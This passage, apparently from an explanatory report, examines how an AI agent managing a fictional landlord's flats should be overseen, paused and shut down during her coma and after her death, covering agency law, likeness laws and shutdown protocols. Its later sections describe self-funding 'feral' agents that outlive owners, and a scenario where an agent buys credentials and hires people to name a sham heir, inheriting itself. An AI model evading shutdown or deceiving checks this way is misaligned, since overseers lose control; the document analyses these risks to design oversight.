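Ana's notary can ask her brother for the other 19 letters, but he is free to refuse, because Ana's instructions to software do not legally bind him. A bank could also ignore Ana's page. To make payments, sign documents or stop the agent in her place, a person needs authority that outsiders have to recognise, usually from a power of attorney, a trust, a will or a court. American law would probably not govern Ana's affairs, since she keeps her money in euros, but it is a useful place to start because it has detailed rules on what happens to an agent's powers when the principal can no longer give orders.

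### When an agent's authority ends

Legal agency arises when one person, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the main rules, drawn from a summary of the common law that American courts often follow. The principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. A human manager who renews a lease the morning after Ana dies, before anyone has told him, can therefore still bind her estate. Under the Arizona State Legislature's statute on powers of attorney, *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, such good-faith acts also bind the people who inherit.

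In the Michigan case *In re Capuzzi Estate*, the court held that actions an agent completed while the principal was alive remain valid after the principal dies. If Ana's manager did everything needed to make a donation on Monday and Ana died on Tuesday, the bank could probably still send the money on Wednesday.

Outsiders get some protection even after the agent learns of the death. A plumber who has taken orders from Ana's manager for two years may reasonably believe that the manager still acts for her. The manager then has what lawyers call *apparent authority*, which lasts until the belief stops being reasonable.

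Incapacity is harder to date than death. According to the American Law Institute, an ordinary agent's authority at common law ends when he has notice that the principal's loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has confirmed the loss. The Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) more simply ends the authority for everyone with notice of the principal's incapacity. In the first weeks of Ana's coma, when the doctors could not say whether she would wake, her manager might have kept his authority under the common-law rule but lost it in Montana.

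A *durable power of attorney* removes this doubt. It is a signed document giving someone authority that continues after the principal loses capacity. More than half of the American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, under which a power is durable unless the document provides otherwise. The person who holds the power must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. Medical surrogates follow a similar order, although medical decisions usually need a separate document.

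The act also allows the holder to make gifts only if the document expressly mentions them. A general power to "manage my property" would probably cover Ana's rent and repairs but not her quarterly donations. The authority does not end just because time has passed, at least under the Ohio statute that Trellis reproduces, so an old power could still be valid after the software company had replaced its model several times.

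A durable power of attorney also ends at death. Alper explains in *What Happens to a Power of Attorney After Death?* that no wording can make it last longer in Florida. In Germany, a power of attorney can continue after death, although the heirs can revoke it.

### What executors and trustees may do

When someone dies, an executor takes control of whatever is still in that person's name. The executor collects money owed to the estate, pays the deceased's debts and taxes, and distributes the rest according to the will or, if there is none, the rules of inheritance. Property that passes automatically, such as a bank account with a named beneficiary, does not go through the executor.

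Ana's page isn't a will, which usually needs a signature and witnesses. An American executor who let the agent keep sending a tenth of the rent to charity would be giving away the heirs' money, and might have to repay it. The page allows the agent to work for up to a year after her death, but this gives it no authority to override the executor or the heirs.

A *trust* can preserve the giving. If Ana transfers the flats to a trustee while she is well, the trustee owns them and must use them for the purposes she set, even during her coma and after her death. Under the Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted, a trustee may delegate work but must choose the agent carefully, define its task and review what it does from time to time. The code was written with human agents in mind, but a trustee who runs software should do the same.

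Cost is the main drawback. If the two flats bring in 2,000 euros a month, the donations come to 2,400 a year. A professional trustee who charged 1,500 a year would use up most of the benefit. Ana might do more good by leaving Clearwell a fixed sum in her will.

Whoever takes over also needs access to Ana's accounts. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is meant to let executors and people in similar roles manage digital property much as they manage physical property, while protecting the privacy the user expected. Nearly every state has adopted it. Under the act, if Ana used a company's own settings to choose what happens after her death, that choice overrides her will. If she never agreed to share the contents of her messages, her executor may get only a list of whom she wrote to and when.

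Under the Illinois version, *Fiduciary duty and authority*, this access "may not be used to impersonate the user". An executor who had the agent reply from Ana's email account in her name would probably break that rule, but closing the account or writing to her contacts as the executor would not.

### Why software is not a legal agent

Ana cannot solve the problem by giving the power of attorney to the AI agent itself. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as a go-between. Powell's reason is that only a person can be a principal or an agent. The law counts companies as persons for this purpose, but treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them.

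*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains why the rules for human agents fit software badly. Agency rests on consent, which software cannot give. The law also disciplines agents by making them repay money or lose their pay, but a program has no money of its own. A principal controls an agent by judging its work, instructing it and dismissing it, so the official commentary presupposes that she keeps the capacity to do these things. A durable power of attorney is an exception to this requirement, but the law makes it for human agents, whose duties a court can enforce.

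When software causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. A recent California law prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

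While Ana is well, she is responsible for what she tells the agent to do. During the coma, the holder of her power of attorney is responsible for running it, and ordinary bills still come out of her money. If nobody holds power of attorney, the agent might keep collecting rent without trouble, but a new lease it signs could be open to challenge. After her death, responsibility passes to the executor. It is unclear whose knowledge counts as notice of her death when only the software has read the email announcing it.

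The company that provides the agent might be liable for a defect, but Desai and Riedl expect its terms of service to say that it doesn't guarantee the agent will work perfectly. Desai and Riedl would rely partly on technical limits set by the websites and banks that the agent uses, and would train agents to avoid conflicts of interest. Kolt doubts that legal penalties are enough when agents act quickly and nobody can interpret their decisions. Holding people responsible for an agent works only if they can control it, so Ana's power of attorney should come with access to the agent's log and a working off switch.

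Some scholars have suggested making AI systems legal persons, which would let them own money and pay for the harm they cause. That would suit an agent like the one Hu and Long propose. But if its funds ran out, an injured tenant would have nobody left to sue.

### Laws on voice and likeness

The rules on property settle who may spend Ana's money. Whether someone may build a replica of her depends mostly on other laws, many of which began as protection for celebrities against unauthorised advertising. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, California's AB 1836, New York's law and the proposed federal NO FAKES Act differ in whom they protect after death:

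| Law | Dead people it protects | What needs permission | How long after death | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Everyone | Commercial use of identity, and knowingly publishing the person's voice or likeness | 10 years, and longer while commercial use continues | In force since July 2024 |
| AB 1836 | People whose identity had commercial value | Digital replicas in films, programmes and sound recordings | 70 years | In force since January 2025 |
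| New York | New Yorkers whose identity had commercial value, and professional performers | Commercial use, and certain replicas of performers | 40 years | Expanded in December 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act | Everyone | Highly realistic replicas of voice or visual appearance | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Not law |

California's AB 2602, also in force since January 2025, protects people while they can still sign contracts. It voids a contract clause that lets a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done, if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had no lawyer or union to represent them. This can keep an actor from signing away every future use of his face, but it does not help someone who never signed anything.

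Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains that New York's right of publicity protects dead people only if their identity had commercial value at death or because of it. A private landlord would therefore rarely qualify. The new version of the law requires consent from heirs or executors for commercial use, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). Mondaq reports that this version took effect on 11 December 2025.

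The NO FAKES Act would cover Ana because it protects living and dead people whether or not they are famous, according to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman. The right would pass on at death and end within 70 years, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* adds that after the first ten years the heirs could renew it for five years at a time, but only by showing recent authorised public use. Ana wanted to be left alone, but to keep strangers from copying her voice in the eleventh year, her heirs would have to use it publicly themselves.

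The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The committee added procedures for the rights of people who died recently, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill without a formal vote, which any senator can prevent by objecting. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its new members take office in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

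The bill would override later state laws on digital replicas but preserve rights to sue that existed on 2 January 2025. Donaldson confirms that the ELVIS Act would survive. AB 1836 took effect one day before the cut-off. New York's expansion came eleven months after it, so it might not survive in full.

### The gap around simulated personality

Suppose Ana's brother commissions a text-only griefbot that makes her jokes, gives her opinions and claims to forgive him. It would probably fall outside the NO FAKES definition, however well it copied her personality. Cole and Borchard (2026), in *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*, quote that definition, which requires a highly realistic representation "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness" of a person. Adding Ana's recorded voice could bring the same replies within the definition.

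Private use is another gap. ElderLawAnswers says likeness laws are strongest against fraud and commercial gain, and much less clear about a relative who builds a personal replica from emails and recordings. The company selling the replica is acting commercially, but it could argue that it sells software to a mourner and doesn't use Ana's identity in advertising.

Copyright gives Ana's estate some control over the messages she wrote, usually for 70 years after her death, so her heirs might object if a company copied those messages. But it does not protect her opinions or sense of humour, and if her brother inherits the copyright, nobody else can use it to stop him from copying the messages.

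In the United Kingdom, the MP Chi Onwurah has proposed a much broader definition. Her *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* describes a bill that she planned to bring to Parliament on 9 September 2026. The bill would ban digital twins made without the person's explicit consent. Its provisional definition includes simulated knowledge, "personality, values and/or preferences", so Ana's text-only griefbot would clearly count. However, the bill also allows for exemptions, and one of the examples is "deceased individuals", so it might protect Ana's personality only until her death. Onwurah used the ten-minute rule, a procedure that lets MPs raise an issue but seldom produces a law.

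### Dead people's data in Europe and China

Existing British data law also protects only living people, and Britain has no general right to one's image. After a death, relatives have to rely on copyright, contracts, duties of confidence or a company's own policy.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to dead people's data, but lets each member state make its own rules for that data. The regulation can still affect a griefbot built from Ana's archive, because the archive also contains information about living people. Her messages to Marta may mention Marta's health, for example, and a company that processes them needs a lawful basis for using Marta's data.

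Since 2016, France has gone further by letting people leave directives on whether companies should keep, delete or disclose their data after death, and name someone to carry them out. A company cannot remove this right through its terms of service. If someone leaves no directive, the heirs get narrower powers, such as closing accounts and obtaining what they need to settle the estate. If Ana lived in France, she could direct a company to delete her messages after her death, which would leave less material for a replica. But her brother would still have the messages she sent him, and the law does not directly address whether he may use them to simulate her.

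China gives relatives a larger role through two laws now in force. Under Article 994 of the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can take action against someone who harms the person's name, image, reputation or privacy. If there are no such relatives, other close relatives can do so. The Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives view, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive.

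In December 2025, China's internet regulator also proposed a ban on services that simulate the relatives of elderly users. Such a rule would protect the person talking to a replica from being deceived by it or becoming dependent on it. It would apply whether or not the dead relative had consented.

### The case for a right to be left dead

None of these laws gives Ana a simple right to refuse. Most give control to her heirs, who might sell a replica she would have hated. The law-review article *A Right to Be Left Dead* argues for a separate right against digital reanimation. American law has usually assumed that the dead cannot be embarrassed, so they have no claim to privacy and nobody can sue for defaming them. But those rules date from before AI could simulate a dead person in new conversations, and people who care how they will be remembered now have more to fear.

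The article accepts that such a right should be narrower than the rights of the living, because a dead person's privacy matters less as time passes and buyers are less likely to think she endorsed a product. It argues that New York and Louisiana were wrong to apply the same tests before and after death. It proposes building instead on the rules for inherited property and letting people give directions in a will. The right would also last for a limited time and require "prior exploitation". If that means commercial use of a person's identity during her life, Ana would get no protection, although mourners mostly want replicas of private people like her.

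Families have a competing claim, because their memories of the dead person are also part of their own lives. A daughter may reread her mother's letters, and it would be harsh to forbid her to ask a program about them. The family of Chris Pelkey believed his avatar spoke for him. But relatives can disagree, and an agent that comforts one may distress another.

Historians and biographers also need to be able to quote Ana and criticise her without her heirs' permission, because otherwise the heirs could prevent her reputation from being reassessed. This is a stronger argument for letting them use evidence about her than for letting them simulate her. A documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic copy of his voice to speak lines he had never said aloud, without telling the audience. Using an actor's voice or labelling the synthetic one would have conveyed the same words without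 suggesting that he had recorded them.

The main objection to the American bill concerns free expression. Cruz was worried about AI-generated satire, and Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship. The bill exempts news, parody, criticism and some work by libraries and researchers. But PYMNTS reports penalties of up to $750,000 per work for online services, which gives them a reason to remove lawful material when in doubt. Many people would give up on restoring a joke video, because its maker has to send a signed objection witnessed by a notary and then wait at least 14 days, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

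A right limited to written refusals would avoid much of this. If Ana wrote "no chatbot may speak as me", companies could not build one for perhaps 25 years. Anyone could still quote her, write a play about her or make a clearly labelled parody. Her refusal could deprive a grieving relative of comfort, but the decision would be hers. If she had written nothing, a ban would be harder to justify, because many people might not mind.

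### Comparing possible overseers

A written refusal still needs someone to enforce it, and the agent that manages the flats needs someone to supervise it. The obvious candidates have very different strengths:

| Candidate | Knowledge of Ana | Conflict of interest | Technical access | Power to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Good if a relative or friend | High if also an heir | None unless Ana arranged it | Strong over her estate, but only after death |
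| Trustee | Often limited | Low, apart from fees | Whatever the contract allows | Strong over trust property, before and after death |
| Relative | Usually the best | Often high | Perhaps a password | None from kinship alone |
| Provider | Only from stored data | Earns fees while the agent runs | Complete | Immediate in practice |
| Court | Depends on the evidence it hears | Low | None, but it can order access | Strong but slow |
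| Independent auditor | Limited to the records and tests | Low if the provider doesn't choose or pay for the audit | Can inspect if the contract allows | None |

No candidate is strong on all four counts. Even a court has the authority to settle a dispute but cannot read the agent's weekly reports.

Sharing authority over an agent helps only if urgent decisions don't need everyone's agreement. Suppose a woman's brother and a notary share authority over her agent. On any given day, the brother has a 20% chance of seeing a message and the notary has an 80% chance, independently of each other. If either can stop the agent, the chance that someone can do so that day is 84% (1 − 0.8 × 0.2). If both have to agree, it is only 16% (0.2 × 0.8). One person should therefore be able to stop the agent, while restarting a suspicious payment can safely require two.

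### Dividing the roles for Ana

Ana could replace line 5 of her page, which makes her brother the overseer, with this arrangement:

1. *A professional manager* holds a durable power of attorney that expressly covers gifts. He runs the agent, answers for it and makes decisions that the page leaves open.
2. *My brother* tells the manager what he thinks I would have wanted. His consent is still necessary for an eviction.
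3. *My notary* keeps the sealed tests and receives every alarm.
4. *An auditor* whom the notary chooses runs the monthly check.
5. *The provider* must carry out a pause within an hour and give notice before it changes the model.
6. Any of the first three may pause a decision for 14 days. The pause affects only that decision, and nobody may repeat it without new facts.
7. Nobody may approve a decision from which he gains. A court settles what remains in dispute.

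The American Law Institute recognises a similar arrangement for human agents, who must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal designates. But Ana's page does not bind a provider just because her brother shows it to customer support. She should put the pause and the right to inspect the agent into her contract with the provider.

Suppose Ana had two adult children, Inés and Tomás, who would inherit in her brother's place. In the fifth month of the coma, Tomás asks the manager to stop the donations because Ana's care is expensive. Inés says their mother would be horrified. Both may be sincere, although each would inherit half of whatever the agent saved.

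The manager first checks whether Ana's account can cover her care for the next year. If it can, her order of priorities gives him no reason to stop the 600-euro donation. He hears both children and lets it go ahead. Under the uniform act, Tomás could ask a court to review the decision, but a lawyer would probably cost more than the eight months of donations, which total 1,600 euros. The manager's decision will therefore usually be final for small sums, so choosing him carefully matters more than giving each child a veto.

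The arrangement also prevents Tomás from switching off the entire agent, which might stop the rent collection and insurance payments along with the donations. He can ask the brother or notary for a pause, but it would cover only the next donation and end after 14 days.

After Ana dies, Tomás wants to sell the flats, while Inés wants the agent to keep managing them. Ana's page forbids a sale, but it cannot bind her heirs. The manager's power ends when he learns of the death, and the executor has to follow the will. If the children inherit equal shares and cannot agree, a court may order a sale. Ana could have prevented this with a trust, but that would have left her children a property they could not freely use. Choosing an executor who is not one of the children would at least avoid the suspicion that one of them was deciding in their own favour.

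The children's last dispute is over a griefbot of Ana. Inés wants a text-only one built from messages her mother sent her, and Tomás cannot bear the idea. The executor can refuse to hand over Ana's email account, but Inés already has the messages on her own phone. Copyright in them may now belong to both children, so Tomás could try to object to the company's copying, though a court might see little harm in private use. The division of roles does not settle this, because nobody on the list has clear authority over a simulated personality.

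Ana could have left Inés a larger share on condition that she never commission a griefbot. Courts in many places would probably uphold such a condition, but to enforce it the executor would have to find out what Inés was doing on her phone, and then take money away from her for something she did because she missed her mother.

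## Establishing that the person has died and handing over or shutting down the agent

According to Ana's page, her agent should stop when her executor takes over, and no later than one year after her death. Neither instruction is much use if the agent never learns that she has died.

### Why an agent may miss a death

Ana's death changes nothing that the agent uses from day to day. It can still access her bank account, the tenants still pay on the first of the month, and its calendar still shows when the next donation is due. The software subscription renews automatically and is paid from the rent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes the same problem on blockchains, where a dead owner's wallet looks exactly like a sleeping owner's.

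Ana's brother will probably call the bank and the funeral home but not think to tell the agent. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026) says that online services have no standard way to receive notice that a user has died or lost capacity. A condolence email might reach Ana's inbox, but an agent that took every such email as proof of death would be easy to fool.

Safeguards triggered by inactivity can also fail to stop an agent that stays active after its owner dies. Microsoft is previewing an inactivity policy for workplace agents. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to the company's documentation, says the policy warns an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy appears to count the agent's inactivity, not the owner's, so an agent that kept collecting rent for a dead landlord would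 not trigger it.

### Four signals of death

The ratings in this table are judgements, not measured error rates:

| Signal | Speed | False alarms | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivity | Weeks or months | Common: travel, illness, a lost phone | Use her accounts so that she seems alive |
| Missed check-in | Days or weeks | Common: the same causes, and forgetting | Answer for her, or keep her from answering |
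| Relative's report | Hours or days | Rare if the relative is honest | Report a death that has not happened, or hide one that has |
| Official certificate | Days or weeks | Rare | Forge it, fake the death or never register it |

Google already uses inactivity to decide when to share data from ordinary accounts. According to the website veda.ng, the user chooses how many months Google should wait and names up to ten people who may then download her data. Google judges inactivity by sign-ins and phone activity, and tries to warn her first.

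The longer a person is silent, the more likely it is that they have died. Suppose that out of 1,000 people like Ana, two die in a given year and 20 others fall silent for a month because they are ill, travelling or locked out of their accounts. After a month of silence, the chance that a silent person is dead is only 2 in 22, or 9%. If two of the 20 are still silent after three months, the chance rises to 50%, but by then a dead person's agent has been running unsupervised for three months. Silence is therefore a good reason to investigate before handing over someone's money.

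RedSwitch, an open-source protocol for shutting down agents, relies on check-ins. The first missed check-in produces a warning, the second alerts backup contacts, and the third starts a 72-hour countdown to shutdown. With daily check-ins, the protocol would have shut down Ana's agent about six days into her three-week trek. The protocol also has the agent report whether its human is active, so an agent that counts its own work as Ana's activity will keep reporting that she is alive.

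A relative's report is the fastest signal that someone has died, but a relative who stands to inherit may have a reason to lie. A death certificate is better evidence, though not final. Flanagan and colleagues discuss MOSIP, a national identity platform that passes official death notices to banks and other services. Authorities sometimes have to revoke these notices, and people may fake a death or leave one unreported.

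Hu and Long combine several signals in their speculative protocol. Anyone can claim that a person has died by putting down a deposit. Registry records, statements from witnesses the person chose and a longer silence from the person all strengthen the claim, and the stronger the evidence, the shorter the period for objections. An authenticated sign of life from the person cancels the claim, and the claimant loses the deposit. The person also decides in advance which kind of death counts, such as brain death or legal death.

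This would protect Ana during the trek if the period for objections lasted until she got home. In the coma she could not object, so the protocol lets guardians suspend the process for someone who is incapacitated but alive.

### A transition that allows for mistakes

Since any signal can be wrong, the agent should begin with steps that are easy to reverse:

1. *Suspend risky actions.* After one credible signal, the agent stops signing contracts and paying new recipients. It goes on collecting rent and paying routine bills.
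2. *Preserve records.* The notary receives a copy of the log, the memory and the settings before anyone can change them.
3. *Verify.* Someone checks with the hospital or the civil registry, without relying on whoever made the report.
4. *Notify the overseer.* The manager, Ana's brother and the notary learn what has happened and which deadlines are coming up.
5. *Narrow permissions.* The agent loses every power that it no longer needs or that nobody can now authorise.
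6. *Transfer, archive or delete.* This comes last because nobody can restore a deleted memory if the report turns out to be false.

*WAKE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents whose owners have died, follows a similar order. The agent first tries to reach its owner through every channel, and then a person the owner chose in advance confirms the death. The agent next enters a "caretaker mode" that pauses discretionary work and continues critical tasks for a limited time. Finally, it archives its memory, reduces it to a structured summary or deletes it, as the owner chose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise recommends narrowing an agent's powers when shutting it down completely would cause a significant loss.

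Shutting down the main agent may not stop other agents it started, such as one advertising an empty flat. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how cancelling the main agent's credentials can also cancel every credential derived from them, including those of its sub-agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that cancelling an agent's current access differs from removing its identity for good. If the identity stays registered, someone might later use it to get back in.

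The executor should receive their own login. Flanagan and colleagues warn that when people share passwords, a service cannot tell whether the owner or someone else is acting. They cite a dead American congressman's account, which promoted a candidate for his old seat.

### Ana's coma and Ana's death

During the coma, the agent should preserve as much of Ana's life as it can, in case she wakes. After she dies, it needs the executor's approval to spend anything.

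| Task | During the coma | After death |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Collect it for Ana | Collect it for the estate if the executor agrees |
| Repairs and insurance | Pay within the page's limits and ask the manager about the rest | Warn the executor of deadlines and pay only what he approves |
| Ana's care | Pay for it first | Pass the final bills to the executor |
| Donations | Continue if her care is covered | Stop |
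| Memory and logs | Keep everything | Keep what the estate needs and later delete the rest |
| Getting control back | Ana, if she recovers capacity | Ana, if the report was false |

A system with one setting for "owner inactive" could not distinguish between the two. ETHGlobal's *DeadAgent* describes a showcase project that monitors a person's blockchain activity and starts distributing their digital assets after a chosen period of inactivity, such as 90 days. With a 90-day setting, a vault belonging to Ana would have started distributing her assets to her heirs about five months before she died.

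In the first week of the coma, nobody answers the agent's questions. It suspends new commitments and contacts her brother, who says she is in hospital. The manager shows the notary his power of attorney and a doctor's letter, and the agent resumes ordinary work under his supervision.

Eight months later, her brother reports her death four days before a donation is due. The agent holds the 600 euros while the notary checks the report with the registry. If it is false, Clearwell's successor gets its money a week late, which does little harm. If it is true, the money goes to the executor. When the executor no longer needs the agent, the notary keeps the financial records for tax and legal disputes, and the provider deletes the private messages and the agent's identity.

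### Blockchain agents without owners

Hu and Fangting discuss agents that could not be shut down this way. These agents earn money by trading or selling services and spend it on computing power. An agent that runs out of money freezes, but anyone can revive it by adding funds, even years later. When its owner dies, nobody is left to correct it, and it may drift towards whatever keeps it funded. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", by analogy with farm animals that escape and breed in the wild.

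Their main real example is Spore.fun, an experiment that developers at the Phala Network launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed it for four months. Each agent issued a digital token, promoted it on social media and paid for its own computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. Each agent was programmed to destroy itself if it failed to do so in time.

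The first agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 none of them was still running, although the first agent had about $114,000 in its wallet. Its developers could stop any agent with a kill switch, and the social network X could suspend an agent's account. The developers had also intervened to protect new tokens from automated traders.

Spore.fun therefore shows that an agent can earn money and pay its own bills, at least for some months in a speculative market. Hu and Rong do not describe an owner dying, so it does not show an agent outliving its owner. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also treat self-funding agents as an "emerging prospect" in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. An agent without a kill switch would be harder to stop, but Hu and Fangting acknowledge that companies could still isolate it, for example by freezing the digital currency it uses.

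### Termination, independence or inheritance

The inheritance standard in Hu and Fangting's paper is fictional. They wrote it as a technical document in the style of real standards for the Ethereum blockchain, called it ERC-42424 and dated it 20 February 2035. They then used language models to help them play both its defenders and its attackers.

Under the fictional standard, a dead owner's agent is inherited, so every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. Two other options were rejected: terminating the agent, because the network it runs on has no off switch, and making it independent, because nobody would be responsible for the harm it does. A registry reports the owner's death, and the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

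Hu and Fangting then show how this could fail:

- *False death reports.* Attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and the protocol gives them her agents.
- *Suppressed reports.* Someone who holds a dead owner's keys blocks the news and keeps the agent's earnings.
- *Sham heirs.* An agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks and names the invented person as its heir. It then in effect inherits itself.

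They also fear that automatic payment on death would give people a reason to kill. Ordinary inheritance can do this too, but a court can look into a suspicious death before anyone collects. To guard against false reports, the fictional standard requires more witnesses, a period for objections and delayed transfers. Each remedy brings back the kind of institution that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. An agent's creator could also ignore the standard, because no one on an open network has to adopt it.

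Choosing between the three options is much easier for Ana's agent, because her provider can switch it off. But the first two failures can happen without a blockchain. Her brother would gain from a false report of her death during the coma, and a provider paid by the month would gain if nobody reported her actual death. A notary who checks the registry herself and meets the executor in person is a fairly good defence against both failures, and against a sham heir.

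### Protocols and provider policies in 2026

No protocol for handing over a dead person's AI agent appears to be in wide use. RedSwitch listed zero registered agents at its launch, and *WAKE* reports no users. ERC-7878, an Ethereum proposal from 2025, lets people leave digital tokens to an heir after an announced death and a waiting period, but it covers passive property, not working agents. *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) proposed rules for agents inside organisations. No working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, had adopted the draft, and its expiry date passed in October. The OpenID Foundation's *Death and the Digital Estate (DADE) Community Group* hopes to create a working group to write protocols.

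Large consumer companies have procedures for a dead user's data. According to veda.ng, an Apple user can choose a contact who, after her death, can get her photos, messages and files by presenting an access key and a death certificate, but not her stored passwords or payment cards. A Facebook user's chosen contact can manage a memorial page but cannot read private messages. Neither arrangement would let Ana's brother take over a running agent. The site reports finding no procedure for a user's death in the public documents of OpenAI or Anthropic. ChatGPT users can name a trusted contact, but OpenAI uses this only for safety concerns, such as signs that a user may be suicidal.

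Workplaces are further ahead. Microsoft lets organisations assign each agent a human "sponsor" who is accountable for it. When the sponsor leaves, responsibility can pass to the sponsor's manager. One Microsoft page describes this transfer as automatic, but the company's setup guide lists it as a task that an administrator must add to a workflow. An employer knows when someone has left and who her manager is, but no organisation keeps track of Ana in this way.

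### End dates and renewal

A fixed calendar end date stops the agent even if every signal of death fails. Ana's limit of one year after her death never takes effect if nobody reports the death. She could add a rule that the agent's authority expires every 90 days unless she or her manager renews it. Microsoft uses a similar rule for workplace agents, whose time-limited access lapses if the sponsor does nothing. If Ana died unnoticed at a random point in the 90 days and nobody renewed the authority, the agent would run for 45 more days on average and 90 at most.

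Builders can apply the same idea to agents that nobody controls while they run. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) mentions one called tee_hee_he, whose passwords were sealed inside secure hardware until a set time so that no developer could act as the agent during the run.

A useful agent could stop because somebody forgot to renew it. If that happened during the coma, the buildings insurance could lapse. When the 90 days run out, the agent should therefore switch to caretaker mode and warn the notary, then shut down a month later if nobody responds. The manager could also renew out of habit, so each renewal should require him to confirm that Ana is alive.

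Keeping the agent running is easier to justify while the person is in a coma, because the agent is still serving someone who may recover. After the person dies, an executor can do the remaining work, so the agent should stop by default. A replica is different because mourners may want it for its own sake.

### The second loss and the wish for permanence

Mourners who rely on a replica of the person who died can feel the loss again when it disappears. Veda.ng cites an August 2026 report that HereAfter AI, a recorded-voice service, had announced it would shut down. Relatives can play saved audio files without the company, but they can't continue the conversation.

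A planned ending may be kinder. Flanagan and colleagues describe a Canadian man, Joshua, who built a chatbot from the messages of his girlfriend Jessica eight years after she died at 23. He talked to it for over a year, and they believe he said goodbye only because the bot had a strict time limit. This is one case, and a deadline could distress someone who is not ready to say goodbye. A company could tell users the end date before the first conversation, remind them as it approaches and let them save the original recordings.

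A provider may go bankrupt without such warning. If Ana's provider failed overnight, her tenants would keep paying rent, but nobody would pay the insurance. Her manager should keep an up-to-date copy of the leases, payment dates and log outside the provider's systems.

A person may want her own agent to last forever. One early participant in Hu and Long's project asked for an agent that would keep improving their photos online, saying "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." Another, from a background of Chinese ancestor veneration, wanted grandchildren to offer digital money, which the agent would spend on its own upkeep. A Buddhist participant wanted the agent to keep doing good through every future life, although Hu and Long note that Buddhist teaching also favours letting go. These few early interviews do not show how common such wishes are.

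A permanent agent can also burden the living, because grandchildren who stop paying for an ancestor's agent may feel that they are letting the ancestor die. Hu and Long's design reduces this pressure by having the agent spend only the income from a fund. If that income falls, the agent cuts back its activities and eventually goes dormant, but anyone can pay to reactivate it.

To continue her donations of 2,400 euros a year indefinitely, Ana would have to set aside 80,000 euros, assuming the fund earned 3% a year after inflation and costs. If she left the same sum to a charity at her death, it would equal more than 33 years of donations, and no agent would be needed.
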